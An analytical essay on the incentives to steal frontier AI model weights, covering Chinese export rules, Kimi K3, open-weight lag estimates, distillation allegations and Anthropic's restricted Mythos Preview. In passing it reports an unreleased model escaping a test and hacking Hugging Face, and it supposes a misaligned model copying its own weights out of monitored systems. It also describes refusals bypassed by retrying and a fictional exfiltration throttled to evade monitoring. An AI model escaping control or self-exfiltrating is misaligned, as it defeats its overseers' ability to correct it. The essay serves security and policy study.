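The story about the passports is therefore still unconfirmed, but some of DeepSeek's leading staff probably do need permission to travel. If so, the Chinese state thinks that a laboratory known for publishing its methods still has something to protect. That could be specific secrets or the skills of people whom China does not want to lose. Bloomberg's sources called preventing leaks a key policy goal, but the restrictions also followed Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company that had moved to Singapore.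 An engineer who emigrates takes both secrets and skills, so it is hard to tell which loss worries officials more. The restrictions also don't show that any foreign service has tried to spy on DeepSeek.

### Beijing's line between open and secret technology

In 2026 the Chinese government also considered limiting open release. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described meetings where Commerce Ministry officials discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, open and closed, including some not yet released. One source said officials had talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law.

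Later in July, President Xi Jinping called on China to "encourage open source and openness", but in the same speech he called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that the government wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed requiring companies to get a licence to export the core technology of leading models. The draft covers weights, checkpoints, source code, model designs and techniques for training models better or running them faster, ChinaTalk reported. It would apply to models that have at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, or rank in the world's top ten on any of several measures. The draft would exempt technology that is already public, and the government promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic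 licensing, for exports involving open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

Under these rules R1's published recipe would still need no licence, while any better method DeepSeek had since developed and kept private could need one if it belonged to a model that met one of the thresholds. This fits the idea that publishing one secret destroys its value without affecting the value of the next. But the exemption may have a simpler explanation, which is that no government can recall a file that people around the world have already downloaded. ChinaTalk also pointed out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models quickly, before the rules become final.

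The government said it wanted to keep AI safe and controllable and to prevent its misuse, for example in attacks on critical infrastructure. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who spoke instead of preventing an outflow of core technologies. The draft serves both aims, but only the second has much to do with espionage.

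Its practical effect is still uncertain. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), companies already have to register such exports, and a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed the process for releasing models openly. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asked whether the new system would be little more than extra paperwork or a real means of controlling open-source AI. On 20 November the law firm Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), still described the list of controlled technologies as a proposal.

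Some companies have since become more cautious. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson reported in November that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of new models and that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. They linked these changes to worries about cyberattacks, not spying. But a foreign intelligence service that wants to study the new Qwen model's weights cannot download them, so it has a reason to steal them.

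## Kimi K3, 2026: how a free near-frontier model changes the value of stolen weights

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. For eleven days people could use it only through Moonshot's own service. On 27 July the company published the full weights, a technical report and three pieces of its training software, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

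K3 came close to the best closed models on general tests. Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* reported that it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about a dozen benchmarks. The best closed American model scored three points higher, and the previous open-weight leader, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps). In a broader ranking of written answers, it finished above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 arrived in June.

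K3 was far behind the leading American models in a test of hacking ability, The Decoder reported, though it did better than GLM-5.2. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how far it could get in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. CAISI attached a wide margin of error to its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability because the estimate came from this one benchmark. For hacking, K3 was therefore a poor substitute for a stolen American model, though it was a good one for some other purposes.

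### Estimates of the open-weight lag

A thief who steals a closed model has an advantage only until a free model matches it. Estimates from 2026 of how long that takes range from about four to eight months.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks of general ability. Its estimate the previous October had been three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives longer lags for particular skills, including six to seven months for hacking, as of October 2026, and about seven for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

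AISI's estimate covers only hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 before AISI had tested K3, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models. It puts the open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than short tasks.

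The estimates differ largely because the organisations test different things. On AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as a closed model five months older, but on the 32-step attack it did worse than one seven months older. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, using a combined measure of ability, put the model about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch's four-month estimate is an average over several models, which hides such differences.

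Developers can also tune their models to public benchmarks, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would turn a lag of four months into one of nearly eight. AISI's tests, however, probably overstate the gap. AISI thought they slightly underestimated open models because it had not tried to get the best possible performance out of them.

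The scores are imprecise. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2.6 scores 152, with a margin of error from 148 to 159. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later in April 2026, scores 159, with a margin of error from 156 to 167, so the two ranges overlap.

A measured lag also describes only the past. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures it by finding the first closed model that reached an open model's score. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but Fable 5 had already scored 60. Anyone who stole GPT-5.4 on its release day therefore had 3.4 months before a free model matched it, while anyone who stole Fable 5 in June could only guess how long its advantage would last. AISI likewise does not treat its result as a forecast of how soon open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two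 closed models made in April 2026.

### The time a thief gains

Let s be the month of the theft, a the month in which the thief would have caught up without stealing anything, and f the month in which a free equal appears. The thief's gain in time is

min(a, f) − s

or nothing, if this comes out negative.

In this example, a closed model goes on sale at month 0 and a thief steals its weights at month 2. If the thief would otherwise have developed an equally capable model by month 12, the theft gains them ten months. If an equally capable free model comes out at month 4, the gain falls to two months. The dates of the theft and the thief's own catch-up are invented. Month 4 is based on Epoch's average lag, treated here as a forecast. The table varies only the lag.

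| Lag used | Month a free equal arrives | Months gained by a theft at month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No free equal | Never | 10 |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 | 2 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Epoch AI, hacking | 6 to 7 | 4 to 5 |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | About 7 | About 5 |
| CAISI, general ability of DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 | About 6 |

A free model of equal capability shortens the thief's advantage in every row. Because the thief misses the first two months of the lag, doubling the lag from four months to eight triples the advantage, from two months to six. The disagreement between Epoch and CAISI over the length of the lag therefore matters more to a thief than it might seem.

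The value of stolen weights also depends on what the thief wants to do with them. Fable 5 came out in June, and K3's weights followed on 27 July. If the front-end coding test is a fair guide, a thief who stole Fable 5 in August to build websites would have had no advantage over someone using K3. Stealing one of the leading American models that month to attack web browsers would still have given the thief an advantage, though nobody could have said how long it would last.

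Whether the theft pays depends on how much each month of advantage is worth. The hypothetical operation described earlier pays only if the weights are worth more than $50 million. If each month is worth $10 million, a ten-month advantage is worth $100 million and the theft pays, but a two-month advantage is worth only $20 million and it does not. If each month is worth $30 million, even a two-month advantage is worth $60 million, so the theft pays despite the free model.

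The calculation leaves out two effects that would further lower the gain from theft. First, it treats a free model as worthless until it equals the stolen one, but K3 could already do most of what Fable 5 could, so a thief who has K3 gains only the difference between the two. Second, a strong open release may help the thief catch up sooner through its own work, since it can train the published model further and learn from the technical report. Both effects are hard to quantify.

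### Why a free model replaces theft better than paid access does

A free open model can reduce the motive for theft even though anyone willing to pay can already use most closed models. The developer of a closed model can monitor every question, refuse to answer or block the account. An intelligence service that wants to analyse secret documents, or a criminal who wants to plan an attack, has good reason to avoid that control.

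A downloaded model removes these obstacles just as a stolen one would. Published weights retain refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but AISI noted that anyone with the weights can often undo it easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI got it to comply by trying again a few times, without undoing the training. K3 helped the two institutes develop attacks without refusing.

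An incident in July 2026 shows why even honest users want this kind of control. OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company could not use commercial models to defend itself because their guardrails blocked cybersecurity work. Rogin and Frankel reported that it instead ran an open model of Chinese origin on its own machines. If no such open model had existed, a less honest user with the same need would have had a reason to steal a model.

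K3 is a less complete substitute for a stolen American model if a government distrusts Chinese software. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, warned of possible "sleeper agents", hidden flaws that stay harmless until triggered. A stolen American model could contain them too, but a government that trusts American developers more than Chinese ones might still prefer it.

### Which motives a free model weakens

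Banerjee's list of reasons to steal frontier weights helps identify which thieves would be satisfied with K3. His argument that a small lag makes stolen weights worth little depends on open models being only "a couple months" behind. Most lags measured in 2026 are at least twice that long, and for hacking they may be more than three times as long.

He was already sceptical that a thief could make money by selling public access to a stolen model. A state such as Russia has too few processors to compete with OpenAI on price. K3 makes this plan even less attractive, because Moonshot charged 40 per cent less for K3 than Anthropic did for Opus 4.8.

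K3 should also satisfy most thieves who want a model without safeguards, though not those who need it for the most difficult kinds of hacking. A thief may still want a closed model's weights in the hope of learning how its developer does research. Banerjee thought that weights alone would reveal little beyond the architecture, unless the laboratory had trained the model on its own internal documents. A thief might then get the laboratory's secrets by asking the model questions, and no open model from another company could provide those. K3 also has little effect on the incentive to steal an unreleased model, because the thief's gain is counted from before month 0 and can last correspondingly longer.

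Banerjee also listed a case with no human thief, in which a misaligned model copies its own weights to computers its developer does not monitor. The existence of K3 would not deter such a model from doing this.

### Computing power and the price of a month

A thief gains nothing from weights it cannot run. Willison (2026) put the size of K3's weights at 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 processor holds 80 gigabytes, so a user needs 20 of them to load the model. Solaiman and colleagues' estimate for Llama 3.1 implies a price of about $25,000 per processor, which brings the total to about $500,000 before servers and electricity. A company or a state could afford that, but most individuals could not.

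Serving a model to many people takes far more computing power than serving it to a few. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new users a few days after K3's launch because it had run out of computing power. If a model's developer cannot meet demand, a thief with fewer processors is unlikely to do better with a model of similar size.

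A shortage of processors reduces the value of stolen weights more than that of free ones. Someone without suitable hardware can rent it from a cloud company and run K3 there openly, but a thief who did the same with stolen weights would be putting the evidence on another company's computers. The thieves with the most to gain from stealing a model are therefore the few states and large companies that own large data centres.

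The bigger uncertainty is how much a month's lead is worth. David Sacks, who was Donald Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and concluded that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours, which researches careers and global problems, observed that Sacks had also pushed to loosen restrictions on American chip sales abroad, so he may not have valued those months as highly as he claimed.

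A model that speeds up AI research could make a short lead very valuable. Banerjee imagined one that makes research five times as fast, so its owner could do ten months of research in two. A thief who stole such a model two months before an equally capable one was released for free could use that time to build something better, and so still be ahead after the release. The open-weight lag could therefore shrink for years without making theft less attractive, as long as each month of lead became more valuable at the same time. Banerjee's figure is hypothetical, and he had an unreleased model in mind, but his reasoning applies to any model that a thief can obtain before rivals do.

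### The accusation against Moonshot

K3 may give would-be thieves a free alternative to stealing a model, but American officials allege that Moonshot built it partly by taking from Anthropic.

On 22 July 2026, five days before K3's weights came out, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that he also alleged that the company had built an internal platform that switched rapidly between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection, and that it had obtained servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 processors. He did not accuse Moonshot of stealing Fable's weights.

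Kratsios published no evidence with the accusation, but some came from other sources. The Insider reported that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it called itself Claude, the name of Anthropic's models, in a significant share of them. According to Fedasiuk, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones.

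Greenblatt's finding suggests that K3 learned from text written by Claude models. It does not show which Claude model wrote the text, or whether Moonshot collected it directly. In February, months before Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. Claude's answers are also widespread on the internet, so any developer may collect them by accident.

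The dates are the main reason to doubt that Fable contributed much. Fable went on sale in June, and K3 launched on 16 July. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quoted a pseudonymous commentator who claimed that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May. That claim is no better documented than the government's. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in just the last stages of training, which take much less time than the main run. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers criticised the lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. Moonshot said that changes to its model design, training and data had made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's.

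Moonshot probably trained on Claude's answers in some form, given Greenblatt's result and Anthropic's earlier count. Outsiders cannot tell from what is public whether it used Fable or how much difference this made to K3. The published weights are not enough to determine this, because tracing a particular ability to its source would require Moonshot's training data.

### The September advisory and the replies

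On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued the joint advisory on distillation mentioned earlier. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these six firms had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory lists which American models each firm targeted and how it disguised its requests. The advisory is therefore more specific than Kratsios's post, but it is still one government's account of its rivals.

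According to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies believe the firms are motivated by savings, since they acquire restricted capabilities in less time and at lower cost. eSecurity Planet reported that these capabilities included reasoning, coding and carrying out tasks independently.

Moonshot had not publicly answered Kratsios by 23 July. Beijing had rejected earlier accusations of the same kind, attributing China's progress to domestic research, investment and international cooperation. After the White House accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation in an April memo, the Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The six firms' responses to the September advisory are less clear. A general denial from a government does little to rebut specific allegations about accounts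 and dates, but the agencies have not released the data needed to check those allegations.

### What extraction reveals about motive

If the allegations are broadly right, they count against the simplest version of the idea that free models leave little worth taking. Good open-weight models were available throughout the period the advisory covers, and Moonshot and DeepSeek could download each other's. Yet both allegedly went to considerable trouble to get at models that were a few months ahead.

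This is the best available evidence that the last few months of capability are worth something to competitors, but it does not show that the same firms would break into a laboratory. Distillation is cheap, and the usual penalty is a blocked account. In the terms used earlier, C and q × L are both small, so distillation is worthwhile even when V is low. Stealing weights costs more and could bring criminal charges or a diplomatic crisis, so a firm might reasonably distill a model but not steal its weights. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood grouped distillation with older methods of economic theft and espionage and called such methods "inherently escalatory". He may be right, but a firm that can get most of what it wants by querying a model has less reason to escalate.

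Publishing good models may itself create a motive to spy. A free model can replace a stolen one for everyone except a developer trying to build the best free model. Moonshot could not have built its reputation by releasing a copy of GLM-5.2. To lead the open-weight developers, it needed a better model than any it could download, and the obvious sources of improvement were its own research and the closed models ahead of it.

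According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House's April memo suggests that saving money is a related motive, since distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. A developer that gives its weights away also has less income to pay for research, so cheap methods matter more to it. 80,000 Hours estimated that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

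However, a developer that keeps its model closed might have the stronger commercial motive to extract, because it can charge for the result, while a developer that publishes its weights shares whatever it extracted with all its competitors. Publishing also makes extraction easier to expose, since outsiders can run the model as many times as they like and count how often its answers give its name as Claude.

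The six firms in the advisory are too alike to show which effect is larger. All of them publish weights for at least some of their models, but they are also all Chinese, subject to American chip restrictions, and behind the American laboratories. Any of these facts could explain their conduct. A better test would compare developers that differ only in whether they publish weights. It could include Chinese developers with mostly closed models, or European and American developers with open ones. Nobody seems to have made that comparison.

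Amodei argued in a statement published by Anthropic in July 2026 that openness matters little. American officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by US companies, and the industry had just published its letter in defence of open weights. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought such a ban. He wrote that many of the firms that run extraction campaigns do release open weights, but that this is "far less relevant" than their backing by an authoritarian state that wants to overtake the United States. The model he fears most, a military model trained in secret, would not be published. He therefore wanted action against chip smuggling and large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

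He is persuasive about the role of chips. A developer that cannot buy enough processors has a strong reason to copy what its rivals have already produced with theirs, and it would have that reason even if it kept its own model closed. There is less public evidence for his claim about state backing. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but it could have been aware of them without paying for or ordering them. CyberScoop reported that the agencies inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy, but six companies under the same pressures might reach that scale without state direction.

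Fedasiuk doubted that distillation explains as much of China's progress as many people in Washington believe. He wrote that Chinese laboratories do serious research of their own, such as Moonshot's earlier work on swarms of cooperating AI agents. He thought ending the extraction campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. He proposed sanctions only for the fraud involved in covert extraction, not for distillation itself, which every AI laboratory uses.

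80,000 Hours put China's best models about six and a half months behind America's, whereas researchers who considered only computing power would have expected a gap of about 13 months. It cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes roughly half of the gap. That is a larger effect than Fedasiuk's "part of the progress" suggests, but the two are compatible.

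Since many of the strongest free models come from these same firms, less distillation would probably mean a longer open-weight lag, and stolen weights would keep their value for longer. In the worked example, the thief gains four and a half months if an equally capable free model appears at month 6.5. If that model appeared at month 13, the thief would already have caught up on its own at month 12, so the theft would gain it ten months. Open-weight developers outside China might offset some of that delay. Unless they did, a government that stopped distillation would give foreign states more reason to steal the weights.

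## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: theft aimed at models that have not been released

Kimi K3 gave thieves less reason to steal the models it matched, but all of those were already on sale. Some critics reject the idea that free models leave little worth stealing, arguing that spies will turn to unreleased models. This displacement argument depends on two claims: that laboratories hold models well ahead of anything a thief can download, and that thieves go after these when released models lose their value. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 supports the first claim, but there is much less evidence for the second.

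### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. The company had first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage its internal systems. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available, largely because it was so good at hacking.

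Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to use Claude Mythos Preview for defence, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all the flaws without human guidance, and that the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had since fixed the ones described here.

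Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, got access for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its product page for a successor.

OpenAI has also withheld models and capabilities from the public. Axios reported in September that the company would give only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. In October, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released. The papers gave outsiders some idea of what that model could do, which might help a spy decide whether it was worth stealing.

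### How long the public waited

On 9 June Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale, which AWS (2026) described as bringing "Mythos-level capabilities" to all customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the company had initially thought Mythos too dangerous to release. The public therefore got a comparable model fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, whose existence the company did not announce for the first six weeks.

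The wait for hacking capabilities was much longer. Fable 5 came with classifiers, programs that detect risky requests and block or limit the model's help with them. Anthropic sold the same model, under the name Mythos 5, without the relevant classifiers only to a small group of approved customers. In November 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally, it still restricted Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations.

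This arrangement complicates the distinction between released and unreleased models, because a released model's weights can still be worth stealing for abilities that its developer does not sell to the public. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights could run them without Anthropic's classifiers and would in effect have Mythos 5. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5.5, which was on general sale, scored 67.6 per cent on a hacking benchmark with its safeguards off, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 per cent.

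The R Street Institute argues that restricting Mythos Preview controlled access to the model but did not stop its capability from spreading within weeks. It cites the results that Vidoc and Aisle got with older open-weight models, and a claim by the Japanese developer Sakana AI that Fugu, its system for coordinating several models, matched Mythos and Fable. These results suggest that stealing Mythos would have helped a hacker less than Anthropic's announcement implied. But flaws in a program are easier to find once someone has announced that it contains serious ones, and Sakana's result is self-reported. Even K3 was far behind the leading American models at hacking.

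### Counting from the end of training

The earlier calculation of how much time a thief gains started from the release date of a model already on sale, but for an unreleased model it has to start when training ends. Suppose a thief steals the model at month 2, the developer releases it to the public at month 6, an equally capable free model appears at month 10, and the thief would have caught up without the theft at month 18. The thief gains 10 − 2 = 8 months. Without open releases, the gain would be 18 − 2 = 16 months. The dates are invented, but the four months between the public release and the free model match Epoch AI's average lag.

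The table compares this theft with later ones.

| Month of the theft | Months gained without open releases | Months gained with open releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2, four months before public release | 16 | 8 |
| 6, on the day of public release | 12 | 4 |
| 10, when a free equal appears | 8 | 0 |

Open releases reduce the gain in every row by eight months, so the unreleased model is also less valuable to a thief. But its advantage over the released model becomes proportionally larger. A thief who waits until release day loses a quarter of the possible gain without open releases and half with them. A spy service that can attempt only one theft therefore has more reason to attempt it early.

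Four of the eight months the thief gains come from the developer keeping the model private until month 6, and the other four come from the open-weight lag. If open-weight developers cut their lag to one month, the thief would still gain five months. At an assumed value of $10 million a month, eight months are worth $80 million, still above the $50 million break-even point of the hypothetical operation described earlier.

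### Why a month with an unreleased model may be worth more

Outsiders cannot buy access to a model that a laboratory uses only internally, and they cannot distil it, because distillation requires the model's answers. A rival that wants to use an unreleased model has to steal it or build its own.

Selective access leaves some customers in much the same position. On 12 June Anthropic disabled access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a US export-control directive (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns*, 2026). The R Street Institute says both models were down worldwide for 18 days. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. This shows that even an allied government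 body can't count on buying what it needs, which gives governments more reason to get their own copy by some means, though there is no evidence here that anyone who lost access thought of stealing the model.

A thief who stole Mythos Preview in March could also have used it to search for flaws before Anthropic's partners fixed them. That advantage would have shrunk as the fixes went out, though perhaps slowly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own models, reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the programme's first weeks, faster than people could fix them.

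Selling access to a stolen model could also become profitable if the public had nothing like it. Banerjee, who otherwise expected such a business to fail, allowed for this exception. He expected the developer to then release its best model and undersell the thief, so the profits would probably not last long.

The main reason to value an internal model more highly is that it may speed up AI research. The evidence comes mostly from developers, who have a commercial interest in impressive figures. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a March survey of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thought the true gain was somewhat lower. The survey preceded the model's announcement, so Anthropic's researchers had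 this help when no rival could buy it.

Anthropic also tests its models by asking them to make a small AI training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. People set the goal and the measure of success in this test, so Anthropic studied judgement separately. It picked 129 points in research sessions where the researcher had made a poor choice, and asked models what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's 64 per cent of the time. Because Anthropic picked points where the researcher had chosen poorly, the result does not mean that the model has better judgement than its staff.

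According to Reuters, Anthropic said in September that Claude led about a quarter of the work of building its next models. This figure was again the company's own measurement.

Research as a whole speeds up less than these figures might suggest. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the company's threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The model had improved on its predecessors by more than the earlier trend, but the company attributed this to causes other than AI-accelerated research. It was less confident in its conclusion about the threshold than it had been for any earlier model. This judgement is compatible with the survey, because researchers can write far more code and still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

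A thief with few processors would wait even longer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, people who hold an open-weight model today can use it but not improve on it, so having the weights does not make them a frontier laboratory. The same limit applies to stolen weights, so a thief would also need its own researchers.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The most detailed account of such a theft is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025. It follows an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, which is about six months behind. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after several competing models, one of them open-weight, match its weaker Agent-0. It then keeps Agent-2 to itself, officially because the model is dangerous but also to use it for research.

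Chinese intelligence first considers stealing Agent-1. It expects perhaps one chance, because OpenBrain will detect the theft and improve its security. If it acts at once, it gets only Agent-1, the weaker model, but if it waits, OpenBrain may become too well guarded. It waits and steals Agent-2 in February 2027.

The thieves use an employee's administrator access to get into about 25 servers that run Agent-2. They extract the encryption keys and copy roughly 4 per cent of the model's three-terabyte file, or around 100 gigabytes, from each server. They limit the speed of each transfer to avoid a noticeable jump in the data centre's traffic. The operation takes less than two hours. A monitoring system detects an unusual transfer, but too late to prevent the theft.

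The scenario gives figures for the value of such models to a research programme. With Agent-1's weights, China could do research nearly 50 per cent faster. Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's own progress on algorithms. If a stolen model makes research m times as fast for g months, the thief gains

(m − 1) × g

months of extra research. A 50 per cent increase adds four months over the eight-month advantage in the earlier example, and eight months over the sixteen-month one. A tripling adds sixteen months in only eight. In this calculation, Agent-2 in a world with open releases is worth twice as much to a thief as Agent-1 in a world without them. The result is probably too generous to the thief, because OpenBrain has more computing power than DeepCent and can make better use of Agent-2.

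*AI 2027* shows how a theft might work and why a state might wait for an internal model, but it isn't evidence that states behave this way, because the spies' motives are invented. The same is true of a similar theft in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, where China learns from its spies what Agent-2 can do and then steals it. *AI 2027* also doesn't test the effect of openness, because it doesn't compare its story with one that has no open-weight model.

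### Displacement and reduction

Under displacement, thieves make the same total effort but aim more of it at unreleased models, whereas under reduction they make less effort overall. The time calculation shows only that unreleased models remain valuable. It does not establish displacement, although the critics' reply is often taken to do so.

Whether open releases shift theft toward unreleased models depends on whether spy services have enough staff for all their targets. Open releases do not make an unreleased model's weights more valuable, so a service that can already attack every worthwhile target would have no new reason to attack unreleased models. It would stop attacking some released models, and its total effort would fall. A service with more good targets than teams, as the largest services probably have, would reassign the freed teams, but their next target might be a chip designer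 or something unconnected with AI.

Suppose an intelligence service makes 20 attempts a year to steal model weights, 12 aimed at released models and 8 at unreleased ones. A strong open model then comes out, and the service cuts its attempts on released models to 2. If it redirects the other 10 to unreleased models (pure displacement), the share aimed at unreleased models rises from 40 to 90 per cent. If it drops those 10 altogether (pure reduction), the share still rises to 80 per cent. A report that spies increasingly target unreleased models would therefore not show whether the open release had reduced theft attempts or redirected them, unless it also gave the total number of attempts.

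To tell the two apart, researchers would need counts of failed and successful intrusions before and after several open releases, with a record of which files the intruders looked for. They would also need to know how much detection had improved, since a laboratory with better alarms will record more attempts even if spies make no more of them. If an open release matched one company's best public model but not another's, attempts to steal the weights of the first company's model should fall more. Counts from chip makers and other industries would show whether spies had moved their effort outside AI laboratories. Laboratories, cloud companies and intelligence agencies probably hold parts of this record, but none appears to have published enough to make the comparison.

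There is one reported case of outsiders accessing Mythos Preview. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model accessed by unauthorised users, Bloomberg News reports* says a handful of people in a private online forum got in on the day of the announcement and then used the model regularly. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, together with information from a data leak at another company. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic was investigating and had found no sign that the access went beyond the contractor's environment.

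The intruders were able to use the model but did not get its weights, and nothing links them to a foreign state. They reportedly used it for harmless tasks that free models could already do, such as building simple websites. Free models evidently did not satisfy them, perhaps because they were curious about a model they were not supposed to have. The incident fits the claim that restricted models attract intruders, but it can't show whether open releases had redirected anyone's effort.

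### Closer guarding and earlier release

Advocates of open weights can accept that unreleased models remain valuable and still argue that openness helps. If free models make older closed ones hardly worth stealing, a laboratory can concentrate its security on the few models that are still ahead. If this cut the hypothetical $10 million operation's chance of success from one in five to one in twenty, the break-even value would rise from $50 million to $200 million. At $15 million per month of advantage, the theft would not pay with open releases, when the advantage lasts eight months and is worth $120 million, but it would pay without them, when the advantage lasts sixteen months and is worth $240 million.

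An internal model is hard to protect because a laboratory gets the most from it by letting many people and programs use it. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely from February. From April, partners could reach it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own, and the forum's members gained access through a contractor. A laboratory could keep its best model on a few isolated machines, but it would lose much of the research speed that made the model worth stealing.

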